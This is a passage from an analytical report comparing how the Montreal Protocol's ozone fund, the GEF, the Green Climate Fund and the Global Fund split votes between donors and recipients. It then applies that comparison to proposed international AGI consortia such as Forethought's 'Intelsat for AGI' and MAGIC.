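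Like other industrialized countries, Russia had to stop using most of the chemicals by January 1996. In 1995 it asked the parties for five more years, on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. The parties sent the request to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as five separate reports, each from a country that expected not to comply. The committee considered each country separately and asked Russia, Belarus and Ukraine for detailed plans.

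The GEF would not approve further projects in those three countries until the Implementation Committee and the parties had broadly approved the plans. Russia had repeatedly failed to report its baseline data, or even to provide estimates when asked. It supplied the full data only when it needed them to get its plan approved. Victor argues that in hard cases like this, discussion worked better when the Implementation Committee could combine it with pressure. The parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals over its objections, and recorded the decision as a consensus with one party dissenting.

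Russian production had already collapsed by then. According to World Bank figures, it fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, while consumption fell from 70,000 tonnes to under 10,000. The Soviet economy's collapse must account for much of this decline, because the foreign money only began to arrive in the mid-1990s.

Closing the remaining plants still took foreign money. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories* describes a special initiative that the World Bank organized to compensate the producers, with another $10 million from the GEF. The head of UNEP said the closures would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. UNEP records that Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 but stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000, almost five years after its original deadline.

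The GEF put the cost of closing the plants at $0.20 per kilogram. Kelly's figures for the ozone fund's closure deals work out at about $3.30 per kilogram in China and $3.70 in India. This does not show that a fund without equal control gets a better price, because the GEF's figure seems to leave out what other donors paid through the special initiative. The plants it covers were also making about a tenth of what they had made in 1990, whereas China and India could lawfully keep their plants running for years.

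The Russian case shows that a large producer can stop making CFCs with money from a fund it does not control equally with donors. But Russia was already in the treaty when it asked for help, and its deadline was about to pass. China and India were outside the treaty when they bargained over the fund, and they could lawfully have stayed out. The terms Russia accepted might not have been enough to bring them in.

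### Equal control, money and other causes

The table compares the main cases. The trade limits were part of the treaty in every one of them.

| Case | Money for compliance | Equal control of that money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialized countries, 1987–1996 | No | Not applicable | Ended their use of CFCs |
| China and India, 1987 to mid-1990 | None guaranteed | Not applicable | Stayed outside the treaty |
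| China and India after London | Yes | Yes | Joined by 1992 and later closed their CFC plants |
| Russia after 1995 | Yes | No | Closed its CFC plants almost five years late |

Developing countries gained money for compliance and an equal say over it together in London, so we cannot tell from their later success how much each contributed. No developing country had the money without the equal say. Donors can spend up to a fifth of their contributions through their own agencies, but the Committee must approve those projects too.

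The evidence about trade limits is better, though it mainly shows where they were too weak. Before the fund existed, the limits did not bring China or India into the protocol, although Mexico joined without a guarantee of money. Victor credits the high membership among developing countries mainly to the trade limits and the fund together, and he does not mention equal seats as a reason for joining.

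DeSombre's explanation begins with the ozone problem. The treaty covered a limited set of manufactured chemicals, while a climate treaty has to cover many more activities. The industrialized countries that were most worried about ozone loss had also caused most of it, so they were willing to regulate their own companies. Some of those companies could then profit from selling replacements.

The treaty helped make substitutes for CFCs cheap. DeSombre rejects the common belief that they were ready in 1987. DuPont, a major CFC maker, had stopped looking for them around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. Many substitutes initially cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. By the mid-1990s, a US tax had roughly tripled the price of many of the old chemicals, which made the new ones more competitive. Developing countries then benefited from products that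 richer countries had already paid to develop. This would have lowered the cost of their phase-out whoever controlled the fund.

Phasing out CFCs was also easier because there were few producers. When the Committee agreed with China and India to close their CFC plants, it cut off much of the remaining supply. Mongolia bought its CFCs from China and Russia, and Kelly quotes an official there who expected decisions in those two countries to determine what Mongolia could import. Kelly concludes that phase-outs were relatively efficient where there were few producers and governments enforced their rules.

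DeSombre argues that the double-majority voting rule helped convince each group that the other could not control the fund's decisions. This is plausible, because delegates in London had argued over that issue. But she offers no case in which a country refused to join under a different rule, or joined because of this one. Writing in 2000, she was also unsure whether the large developing countries would give up CFCs. They did, which removes her main doubt about the treaty but does not show which part of it persuaded them.

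The economist Scott Barrett explains the treaty's success without relying on the fund's voting rule. Each country benefits when others protect the ozone layer, so each has a reason to let others bear the cost. Because no world government can force states to take part, a treaty has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by staying out. In a 1994 paper, Barrett showed that such a treaty could attract many members mainly when it added little to what countries would do on their own.

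The richest CFC users nearly met that condition. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring long-run benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if the treaty worked. Even if the benefit estimates were ten times too high, acting alone would have been worthwhile. Kelly notes that, on this view, the treaty was partly symbolic for the wealthiest users, who would have made cuts without enforcement.

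Poorer countries had less to gain from the ozone treaty and more urgent uses for their money. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade limits and payments brought them in. A threat to stop trading works only if losing the trade would cost an outsider more than joining, and if members are willing to carry out the threat. The treaty's members were willing because the limits protected their own industries from competitors that could still use CFCs. The threat also grew as more countries joined, since each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners. Payments covered the costs of countries that would otherwise have lost by joining.

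In this account, a payment has the same effect whoever controls it, provided that it is large enough and the recipient expects to get it. A defender of equal control can reply that it was hard to make recipients expect the money. Developing countries were being asked to give up CFCs for good in return for money that donors would pay over many years. Seats on the Committee gave them some assurance that donors would not add conditions later, but no assurance that the money would continue.

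Kelly's evaluation for the World Bank gives equal control the most credit. It calls the fund's balanced representation and consensus "an unprecedented model of international cooperation" and says the fund built partnerships on "equality, not dependence." Kelly's team attended a Committee meeting in April 2003 and interviewed participants from both groups, so its account of how members worked together is informed. The evaluation does not compare the Committee with a similar body that used a different voting rule. It also credits the fund's narrow goal and its regular use of scientific and technical advice.

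Kelly also found that the members were less equal in practice than under the rules. By informal arrangement, the United States, Japan, and at least one of China and India were present at every Committee meeting, while most other countries took turns. Some of the cooperation that the evaluation credits to equal representation may have come from the constant presence of the largest donors and recipients, which a different voting rule could also have secured.

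China and India made their ratification conditional on a larger fund, which is the best direct evidence of what they wanted. Kelly records no similar condition about seats, but the two countries may still have cared about control. Delegates in London had also agreed to balanced representation, so China and India may not have needed to demand it separately.

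## How other international funds divide the votes

The ozone fund has had the same voting rule since it opened, so its record cannot show how another rule would have worked. Three other funds divide power between donors and recipients differently. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which helped pay for Russia's phase-out, gives larger donors more votes. The Green Climate Fund finances projects that cut emissions or help countries adapt to climate change. It gives donors and recipients equal numbers of seats, but until 2019 any member could block a decision. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (the Global Fund) requires a large majority in each of two groups, which include charities and a company as well as governments.

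### Votes by contribution at the GEF

The GEF began as a pilot program of the World Bank, and each country's votes depended on its share of the Bank's capital. Developing countries called for a more democratic system. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025), the GEF became a separate institution with its own voting rule in March 1994.

The Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and 2 from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member represents one or more countries and can cast their votes separately. Formal votes are counted by country and by contribution, so the split of seats matters less than it seems to. Under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a decision needs the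 support of 60 percent of all participating countries, and the countries in favor must also have given 60 percent of all contributions.

The GEF has 186 participating countries, so passing the first test takes 112 votes. Any 75 countries can block a decision, and so can donors that have given just over 40 percent of the money. Developing countries and donors each have a veto as a group, as they do on the ozone fund's Committee. But the largest donors have far more weight than the small ones, while a recipient that has contributed nothing has a full vote in the first test.

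The GEF weights a donor's vote by the total it has paid over the years. A country that gave generously in the 1990s keeps much of its voting weight after it stops paying, and a new donor needs years to catch up. Unpaid pledges add no votes, whereas a donor in arrears to the ozone fund keeps its full vote.

A vote in the GEF Council usually takes about six months. Under the Council's rules of procedure, as recently amended (GEF 2024), members normally vote at the meeting after the one at which they receive the written motion, and the Council usually meets in June and December. The GEF (2025) describes its Council as deciding by consensus.

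Any four Council members who think a project breaks the GEF's policies can also send it to the next meeting, and it then goes ahead only if the Council finds that it complies. Donors with more than 40 percent of contributions could block that finding in a vote.

### Two versions of equal seats

The Green Climate Fund's Board has 24 members, half from developed and half from developing countries. If they cannot reach consensus, they may vote, and a proposal then needs four-fifths of the members present and voting, which is at least 20 if all 24 vote. It still fails if four or more members from either group vote against it.

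Before a proposal goes to a vote, the two co-chairs must jointly decide that members have exhausted all efforts at consensus. If anyone objects, the co-chairs need a four-fifths vote to confirm that decision, so five members who want to keep talking can prevent a vote on the proposal. Some decisions always require consensus, including any change to the voting procedure and any policy that bars particular developing countries from a type of finance.

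The Global Fund has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. Under its bylaws, the first group has eight donor seats, one company and one private foundation (Global Fund, 2022). The second has seven developing countries, two non-governmental organizations and a representative of people living with the diseases the fund targets. A motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group. When everyone attends, that means seven of ten votes, so the seven developing countries can approve a motion in their group without the three civil society members. If one country doesn't support it, the other six need a vote from one of those members.

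The Global Fund can also approve or refuse funding without a vote. A motion to fund something passes unless four members of either group object, but blocking a motion not to fund something takes four objections from each group. A refusal would therefore stand if all ten members of the recipients' group objected but only three from the donors' group joined them.

### One proposal under four rules

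Suppose every recipient government wants to raise a fund's limit on grants, but donors who have given 45 percent of the fund's money oppose this. The other donor governments support it, and every member attends and votes.

| Fund | What the proposal needs | Result | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Ten of 14 votes, with four from each group | Passes with up to three votes against, fails with four | How many opponents sit on the Committee that year |
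| GEF | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | Fails, since at most 55% of contributions are in favor | None |
| Green Climate Fund | Four-fifths of votes, and fewer than four against from either group | Passes with up to three votes against, fails with four | How many of the 12 developed-country seats the opponents hold |
| Global Fund | Seven of ten votes in each group | Passes with up to three votes against, fails with four | How many of the donor group's ten seats vote against, including the company and the foundation |

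The donors' combined 45 percent share of contributions determines the outcome at the GEF but has almost no bearing on the outcome at the other three funds. Three donors that had each given 15 percent would win at the GEF and lose at the others. Five donors that had each given 9 percent would win under every rule, provided they all had seats.

Four votes from one group can block a decision in all three funds with equal seats, but the size of the groups varies from fund to fund. Four votes are 57 percent of a group on the ozone fund's Committee, 40 percent at the Global Fund and 33 percent at the Green Climate Fund. A minority of donors can therefore block a decision in the two newer funds. On the ozone fund's Committee, donors need either a majority of their group or support from some recipients.

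The ranking changes when opponents come from both groups. If three donors and three recipients vote against a motion at the Global Fund, it still passes, with seven votes in each group. The same six votes would defeat it on the ozone fund's Committee or at the Green Climate Fund, since five are enough at either. The Global Fund's rule protects donors and recipients as blocs, but not a minority spread across both.

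Abstentions matter even more. If every recipient votes in favor, three donors vote against, and the other donors abstain, the count at the Green Climate Fund is twelve to three. That is exactly four-fifths, so the proposal passes without a yes vote from any developed country, provided that abstainers do not count as voting. It would fail in the other three funds, because each requires some donors to vote yes. Donors at the Green Climate Fund can block such a proposal only if at least four of them openly vote against it.

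### The Green Climate Fund's years of deadlock

The Green Climate Fund took eight years to adopt its voting rule. Its 2011 founding document required the Board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases where consensus failed. Until the Board adopted that procedure, every member had a veto.

Members of the Green Climate Fund's board used their veto over projects. According to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*, Britain refused in 2017 to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. In 2018 the American member blocked a Chinese project, although the United States had gone back on $2 billion of its own pledge. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reported that members also kept deferring some policies instead of rejecting them.

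At the worst meeting, in July 2018, members argued at length over the agenda and approved no projects, and the executive director resigned. The members also could not agree on how to proceed while the developing countries' co-chair was absent, though insiders told Devex, a development news site, that people had made too much of this. In Bahrain that October, the co-chairs proposed a voting procedure, but the Board could not agree on it.

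Developing countries disagreed among themselves. Small island states and other vulnerable countries joined donors in asking for a vote, because they wanted money to flow faster. Larger emerging economies resisted what they saw as an attempt by donors to impose conditions. A veto is worth more to a country that expects to be outvoted than to one that mainly needs the Board to approve something. China had reasons to support either position, since the veto had protected it from other members' policies but had also just blocked one of its projects.

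Negotiators started from a two-thirds majority. The American member had called for 75 percent, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the fund. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran resisted longest, and at 3 a.m. on 9 July 2019 the Board settled on 80 percent with the four-vote block. *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019) quotes unnamed sources who said the decision was "a condition" for developed countries to contribute more. The timing is consistent with this, because the fund was about to ask donors for new pledges.

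The Board held its first vote at its next meeting, in November 2019, and approved $100 million for an Asian Development Bank project. This appears to have been the Chinese project that the United States had stopped a year earlier. If so, within four months the rule had the effect its supporters wanted.

The Green Climate Fund case also bears on whether the ozone fund's unused voting rule has any effect. Both funds had equal seats and preferred consensus, but only the ozone fund could fall back on a vote, and its Committee has no comparable record of single members blocking projects that the rest wanted. This is some of the best evidence available that the option of a vote can restrain lone objectors even when nobody calls one. It is not conclusive, because the Green Climate Fund's Board was also larger, still had to write most of its policies, and was dealing with an American government hostile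 to the whole enterprise.

A formal voting rule also does not guarantee that members will use it. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organizations have voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide without a vote.

### Whether donors take control back through their money

Wealthy states usually prefer institutions in which they hold most of the votes, yet they agreed to equal seats at several climate funds. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (*International Organization*, 2020), the political scientists Erin Graham and Alexandria Serdaru argued that donors can accept fewer votes if the funding rules let them keep control in another way.

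The funding rules that matter most are whether contributions are voluntary and whether donors can earmark them, meaning restrict them to certain countries or purposes. If contributions are voluntary, a donor that dislikes a board's decisions can give less next time. If the donor can also earmark its money, the board has little left to decide. For example, if a donor gives $100 million solely for solar power in East Africa, recipients cannot vote to spend it on sea walls in the Pacific, even if they hold half the seats.

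Graham and Serdaru examined the formal rules of institutions that finance climate projects. Institutions with more equal voting tended to have looser rules about funding, as the argument predicts. But this pattern comes from a fairly small number of institutions with many of the same donors, and it doesn't establish the cause. Earmarking also spread through the UN system in these decades, including to agencies whose voting rules had not changed, so some of the newer funds may have allowed it just because it was becoming common.

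The Green Climate Fund supports half of the argument, but not the half about earmarking. Its contributions are voluntary, the United States withheld most of what it had promised, and donors reportedly used the coming round of pledges to get the voting rule they wanted. But the 2019 procedure rules out a vote on any contributions policy that "allows for geographic or sectoral restrictions". The Board can adopt such a policy only by consensus, so one developing country can block it. Recipients seem to have anticipated that donors could gain control through earmarking, and used their equal position to prevent it.

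The ozone fund fits the argument less well. Donors and recipients have equal seats, yet donors pay shares based on the UN scale into a common pool, and the Committee must approve even the part they spend through their own agencies. If the argument held strictly, donors that had given up control of the votes would have insisted on looser terms for their contributions.

Donors must agree to each replenishment, so Graham and Serdaru could reply that these contributions are less compulsory than they look. But donors' control over the amount of money does not explain why they gave up the power to choose where it goes.

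The ozone fund's narrow purpose probably gives donors less reason to earmark their contributions, because the board has few ways to spend them. A donor knows that its money will help replace a short list of chemicals, whichever country receives it, whereas money given to a general climate fund might be used for a dam, a forest or a line of credit.

At the Global Environment Facility, donors' votes grow with their contributions, and donors also decide for themselves how much to pledge. Donors evidently do not always give up one kind of control to get the other, and they take both when recipients let them.

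*Rethinking governance in international climate finance*, from the Stockholm Environment Institute, argues that donors should not have this control. It says that climate finance is restitution for harm, not aid, and that recipient countries should decide how to allocate it. Developing countries made a similar claim about the ozone fund in 1990. But donors that don't accept that recipients are entitled to the money can still decline to pay into a voluntary fund.

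### Money, speed and satisfaction

Nobody has isolated how a voting rule affects how much donors give, and the simplest comparisons support different conclusions. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that the vast majority of GEF donors had paid what they promised, on time. In the ozone fund's early years, its donors also paid most of what they had agreed to, under a rule that gave them no extra votes for doing so.

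The Global Fund raises far more than either, although its donors hold only half the votes. They pledged about $15.7 billion for 2023–2025 and about $11.3 billion for 2026–2028. The voting rule was the same both times, so something else caused the drop. Donors to the Green Climate Fund pledged about $9.8 billion in October 2019, three months after the deal on voting. That total was slightly less than the fund's $10.3 billion in starting capital, and the United States pledged nothing. The deal may have kept other donors from leaving, but it did not visibly increase the total.

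Equal blocs create one problem for fundraising. A country that starts giving to the GEF gains votes automatically. At the Global Fund, however, a ninth donor seat would upset the balance between the groups unless recipients also got another seat or an existing donor gave one up. Garmaise's *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board* describes the compromise, which was a seat without a vote. The bylaws now reserve it for public donors that have each pledged at least $10 million and are not part of a voting constituency.

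The most quoted figures on speed come from Joe Thwaites of the World Resources Institute, a research organization. He calculated the share of approved money that four funds had paid out in their first four years, and Climate Home News reported the results. The Green Climate Fund had paid out 10 percent, the Climate Investment Funds 17 percent, the GEF 26 percent and the Adaptation Fund 42 percent.

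The ranking does not show that donor control makes a fund faster. The fastest was the Adaptation Fund, where developing countries hold most of the board seats. The Climate Investment Funds, where donors and recipients have equal seats and decide by consensus, came third. But these percentages cover only the period after a board approved a project, so they leave out any time members spent blocking it. Much of the delay after approval had nothing to do with votes. For example, the World Bank took three and a half years to get from accreditation by the Green Climate Fund to signed project deals. The Adaptation Fund also supported small projects, which are easier to start.

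Approvals are a better measure of deadlock. The Green Climate Fund's Board approved $5.23 billion between late 2015 and July 2019, or about $1.4 billion a year. The fund reported a total of $18 billion in active projects by mid-2025, which works out at about $2.1 billion a year since the voting rule changed. The Board approved a record $1.225 billion at one meeting in 2025. But a young fund would have grown faster with practice anyway, and the Board also had second and third rounds of pledges to spend.

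There is even less evidence about recipients' satisfaction. The World Resources Institute's *Power, Responsibility, and Accountability* describes developing countries as wary of the GEF and the development banks, which they see as having long served contributors' interests. Countries that share a seat can also feel remote from decisions. An evaluation by the GEF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended fixing problems in the constituencies, the groups of countries that share seats, to give members a stronger sense of ownership. Recipients were also dissatisfied with the Green Climate Fund, despite having equal seats, and one of their main complaints was that money arrived slowly. A recipient might reasonably prefer a board it does not control if that board delivered grants faster.

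The funds also do different work. The ozone fund serves one treaty with dated limits on named chemicals, while the GEF serves six conventions, as the Environmental Investigation Agency (2025) points out. An ozone project can end once a factory has new machines, but the Global Fund must keep paying because patients with HIV need medicine for life.

Recipients' bargaining power also depends on the task. China and India had leverage because they could keep making CFCs, but a government cannot put much pressure on donors by threatening to leave its own malaria untreated. Equal votes at the Global Fund may therefore give recipients influence they could not have won by refusing to cooperate.

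## What AGI consortium proposals offer countries outside them

Several published plans would have one group of states build the most advanced AI while the rest of the world refrains. Most give few details of what the rest would receive in return. An exception is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and modeled it on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network.

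Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and does not currently intend to take it further. Its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. These details are still worth examining because few other proposals describe benefits, votes and penalties fully enough to check how they fit together.

### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

The consortium would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) have companies essential for making advanced chips, which gives them some leverage over American AI. Other countries and very large companies could join later by buying equity. China could join this way, but Forethought does not include it as a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse. The consortium would hire one or more AI companies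 to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

A country that stayed outside the consortium could still become a non-member in good standing, which receives benefits in return for refraining from frontier AI training. It would have to show that it had not tried to train a model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the consortium's permission. It would also have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members.

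An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If it averaged 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^27 operations would need about 290,000 of these chips for 100 days. Few countries could attempt this soon, so the promise would restrict most of them little at first. But the consortium could change the threshold, and might lower it as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous.

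In return, non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the consortium's models and could trade in AI products. They would also get some of the consortium's equity, and so a share of its profits. Members would promise them a fair share of "newly-valuable resources" and promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Members would get these benefits too, along with profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. A non-member could therefore use the consortium's models but apparently could not buy the chips to run advanced models of its own.

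A country that broke its promise would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the consortium's members. The draft treaty sets no matching penalty for a consortium that breaks its own promises. Forethought does propose safeguards against the United States taking over the project, but non-members would have no part in them. Every founder's leaders could shut down the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders.

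### How much of the offer is new

Most countries already have some of what the consortium would offer. In January 2025, people in most of the world could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The exceptions included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most countries can also buy and sell AI products.

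Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Forethought's trade terms could work this way. A country that refused the deal would be worse off than it is now, while one that accepted would keep roughly the access it already had.

A defender of the plan could reply that several companies now compete for customers, but a consortium with a monopoly on AGI might sell to nobody outside it. A guarantee of access would then be worth far more than it is today.

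The equity would be new. The consortium would reserve 10 percent of its equity for countries in good standing, dividing half equally among them and half by population. If 150 non-members with six billion people between them qualified, and the consortium were worth $10 trillion, a country of 60 million people would get equity worth about $3.3 billion from the equal half and $5 billion from the other, for a total of about $8.3 billion, or $139 per person. An island state of 100,000 people would get about $3.3 billion, or more than $33,000 per person.

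These shares would pay nothing until the consortium made a profit, and the draft sets no minimum payment. The consortium could also hand its intellectual property to a private company, whose owners might then get much of the profit. The ozone fund bases its payments on the recipient's cost of complying, whereas Forethought's plan would base them on the consortium's earnings. A country that gave up a promising AI industry would get no more than a country of the same size that had never had one.

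### Who would hold the votes

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders a combined 15 percent, and countries in good standing 10 percent. The consortium would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to members that joined later. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to amend the treaty, would need a two-thirds majority.

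If every share carried a vote, the nine founders could pass a major decision against the wishes of everyone else, because they hold 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed. They would have to be almost unanimous, since their margin is only a third of a percentage point and the eight smaller founders hold nearly 2 percent each on average. All the other shareholders together hold 33 percent, just short of a blocking minority. The United States could block any decision by itself but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major one.

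This is close to the rule in Intelsat's early years. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), key decisions without unanimous agreement needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which had to include at least some European votes. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for certain decisions, and the United States could then proceed without any European votes.

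In the AGI plan, however, companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, and could make major decisions alone.

The United States would also start with this power if unsold shares carried no votes, and would keep it until other countries had bought more than 1 percent of the equity. A rule meant to limit the United States on the most important questions might therefore not limit it when the consortium made its first choices, such as which company should build AGI.

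The draft treaty doesn't make clear whether non-members would vote. Vote share would be proportional to equity, and non-members in good standing would hold equity. But the draft also lists influence over decisions as something members receive in addition to what non-members get. The board would consist of countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and non-members would receive their shares without investing. The table gives the results under both readings, assuming that the 10 percent goes only to non-members.

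| Do non-members vote? | Who holds the 23 percent? | U.S. share of votes | All founders' share | Extra points the U.S. needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Countries | 52.0% | 67.0% | 14.7 |
| Yes | Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 87.0% | None |
| No | Countries | 57.8% | 74.4% | 8.0 |
| No | Companies, or nobody yet | 77.6% | 100% | None |

The extra points in the last column are percentages of total equity. If non-members do not vote, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points, rather than 22, for the United States to reach two-thirds alone. Forethought could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity, so that the United States would always need the extra 14.7 points.

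In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five others to agree, and any four founders could block the decision. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote. Leaving out the founders' agreement may be an oversight, because Forethought describes the rule for major decisions as placing "meaningful constraints on US power".

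If the founders' condition were restored, the rule would somewhat resemble the ozone fund's double majority, since a decision would have to pass two counts. But the second count would include only founders, so it would protect Japan or Germany from the United States without giving the countries that refrain any protection from the founders.

### Who decides whether a country has kept its promise

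The members would also vote on whether a country is in good standing. The draft treaty lists this as a major decision but does not specify what happens if neither side has two-thirds. If removing the status took a two-thirds vote, a country could keep it with just over a third of the votes. If a country had to win two-thirds to gain the status, the United States alone could refuse it. If the vote took place before the consortium had sold any shares, the United States could probably decide the matter either way.

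Suppose a country reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^26 operations, but the consortium's analysts estimate 1.2 × 10^27. The country's trade in AI products would depend on which figure was right. The draft provides for an expert committee to judge whether AGI has arrived, but no such committee to settle a dispute like this. The states voting on the dispute would also own most of the company whose potential competitor they were investigating. Under the ozone treaty, a separate committee examines such cases and then all the parties decide.

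Non-members would have little control over their other benefits either. The draft does not count the price of access to the models as a major decision, so the United States could presumably set it alone. The founders could amend the treaty to reduce the 10 percent of equity meant for non-members. Enforcing the consortium's agreements would take a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block enforcement of a promise it had broken.

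The arrangement would also be temporary, with the members replacing it within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought wants to avoid locking in major decisions too early, which is reasonable when nobody knows what AGI will do. But a country that had refrained for a decade might have to renegotiate its share of the profits just as that share became valuable.

Forethought acknowledges that the plan is unfair to most of the world. It gives the United States a majority because it doubts that Americans would accept less, and because it thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any partners. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that most of the gains could come from giving other countries inside the consortium influence over a small number of decisions. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to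 develop AGI*, the author says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all.

### Joining the ban instead of staying outside

An earlier plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would have offered nothing to countries that stayed outside. It proposed a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would stop all other training runs on their territory above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's. About 290 of the same chips could reach this limit in 100 days, so it would affect many more companies and universities.

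The benefits would go to all signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first to be scientific, such as new medicines, which the facility could share with each additional country at almost no cost. Profits would come later, if the facility built powerful general systems safely. Members would block exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not sign, and to signatories that broke the rules.

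Compared with Forethought's offer, this is less harsh than it looks. A country could sign the ban without taking part in the most sensitive research, which would leave it in a position like that of a non-member in good standing, but with the advantage of being a party to the treaty. However, MAGIC sets no voting rule and no formula for dividing the benefits, so it is impossible to work out how much influence such a country would have.

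Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for countries agreeing to restrict a dangerous technology, but do not discuss the Multilateral Fund or how its Committee votes.

More recent plans also rely mainly on pressure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign first and then press other states to join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward AI far more capable than people, and are the first members of the agreement's governing council. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join the council later, but it would preferably stay small so that it can act quickly.

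The usual reward for joining is access to technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a set of institutions, including an AI project run by the United States and its allies, with access to advanced chips as a key incentive to take part. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would deny non-parties access that parties receive, on the grounds that unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence.

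Some countries could also reject all such offers and build advanced AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have some AI capability, to do this together. It compares such a partnership to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. A country that thought the partnership could succeed would want more from a consortium than a country whose only alternative was to buy foreign models.

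### Selling shares to the world

Under the open global investment model, which dates from 2025, one or more companies would develop AGI, most likely in the United States, and governments and private investors everywhere could buy their shares. Other countries would not be asked to refrain from developing AGI themselves. Foreign shareholders would rely on ordinary property law to protect their investments. The American government would promise not to seize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, and some data centers would be abroad to make a seizure harder.

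Foreign owners might have little control. In one version, the company issues three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. If it sold a million one-vote shares around the world and gave its founders 10,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, the public would own 99 percent of the company but have only about 9 percent of the votes.

The same version could reserve the stronger shares for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Offering votes in return for good conduct is closer to the ozone bargain than the rest of the model is. But a country's influence would still depend on how much its people and government could afford to invest, so a poor country that accepted the framework would gain the right to buy votes without the money to buy them. Shareholding might make a rival such as China a little less eager to race, though the model assumes that China could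 continue its own projects.

### Benefits that a consortium can take back

The GovAI report gives the fullest account of what a consortium could share, although it does not propose one. Leading states could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers. They could also share access to finished systems or the money that AI earns. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading state could offer any of these benefits on condition that the recipient takes part in safety agreements, and that a country might then gain more by accepting the offer than by joining a risky AI race.

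Sharing chips could defeat the purpose of such a deal, because a country that had promised not to build frontier AI could use them to build it anyway. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the leader's advantage and encourages a lagging country to start racing.

Access to finished models is safer for the consortium, which can monitor how people use them and cut off a country that breaks the rules. It is less secure for the recipient, because a government that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign AI system may have to accept new demands to keep it. Access is also less useful in poor countries, where fewer people are online. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in 2023 only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online.

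Money is the most flexible benefit, and a country can keep what it has already received, but future payments are less certain. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies early and distribute the dividends. Recipients would then not rely on a yearly budget, provided the states building AI did not control the fund.

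*Sharing the AI Windfall*, which looks at the subject from the American government's point of view, separates sharing benefits from sharing power. Giving another country money or monitored access to a model leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, while giving it a real vote on how to use the most advanced systems shifts that balance. The essay argues that benefits alone might not persuade China to stop its own program, because the United States could break the deal after China had stopped.

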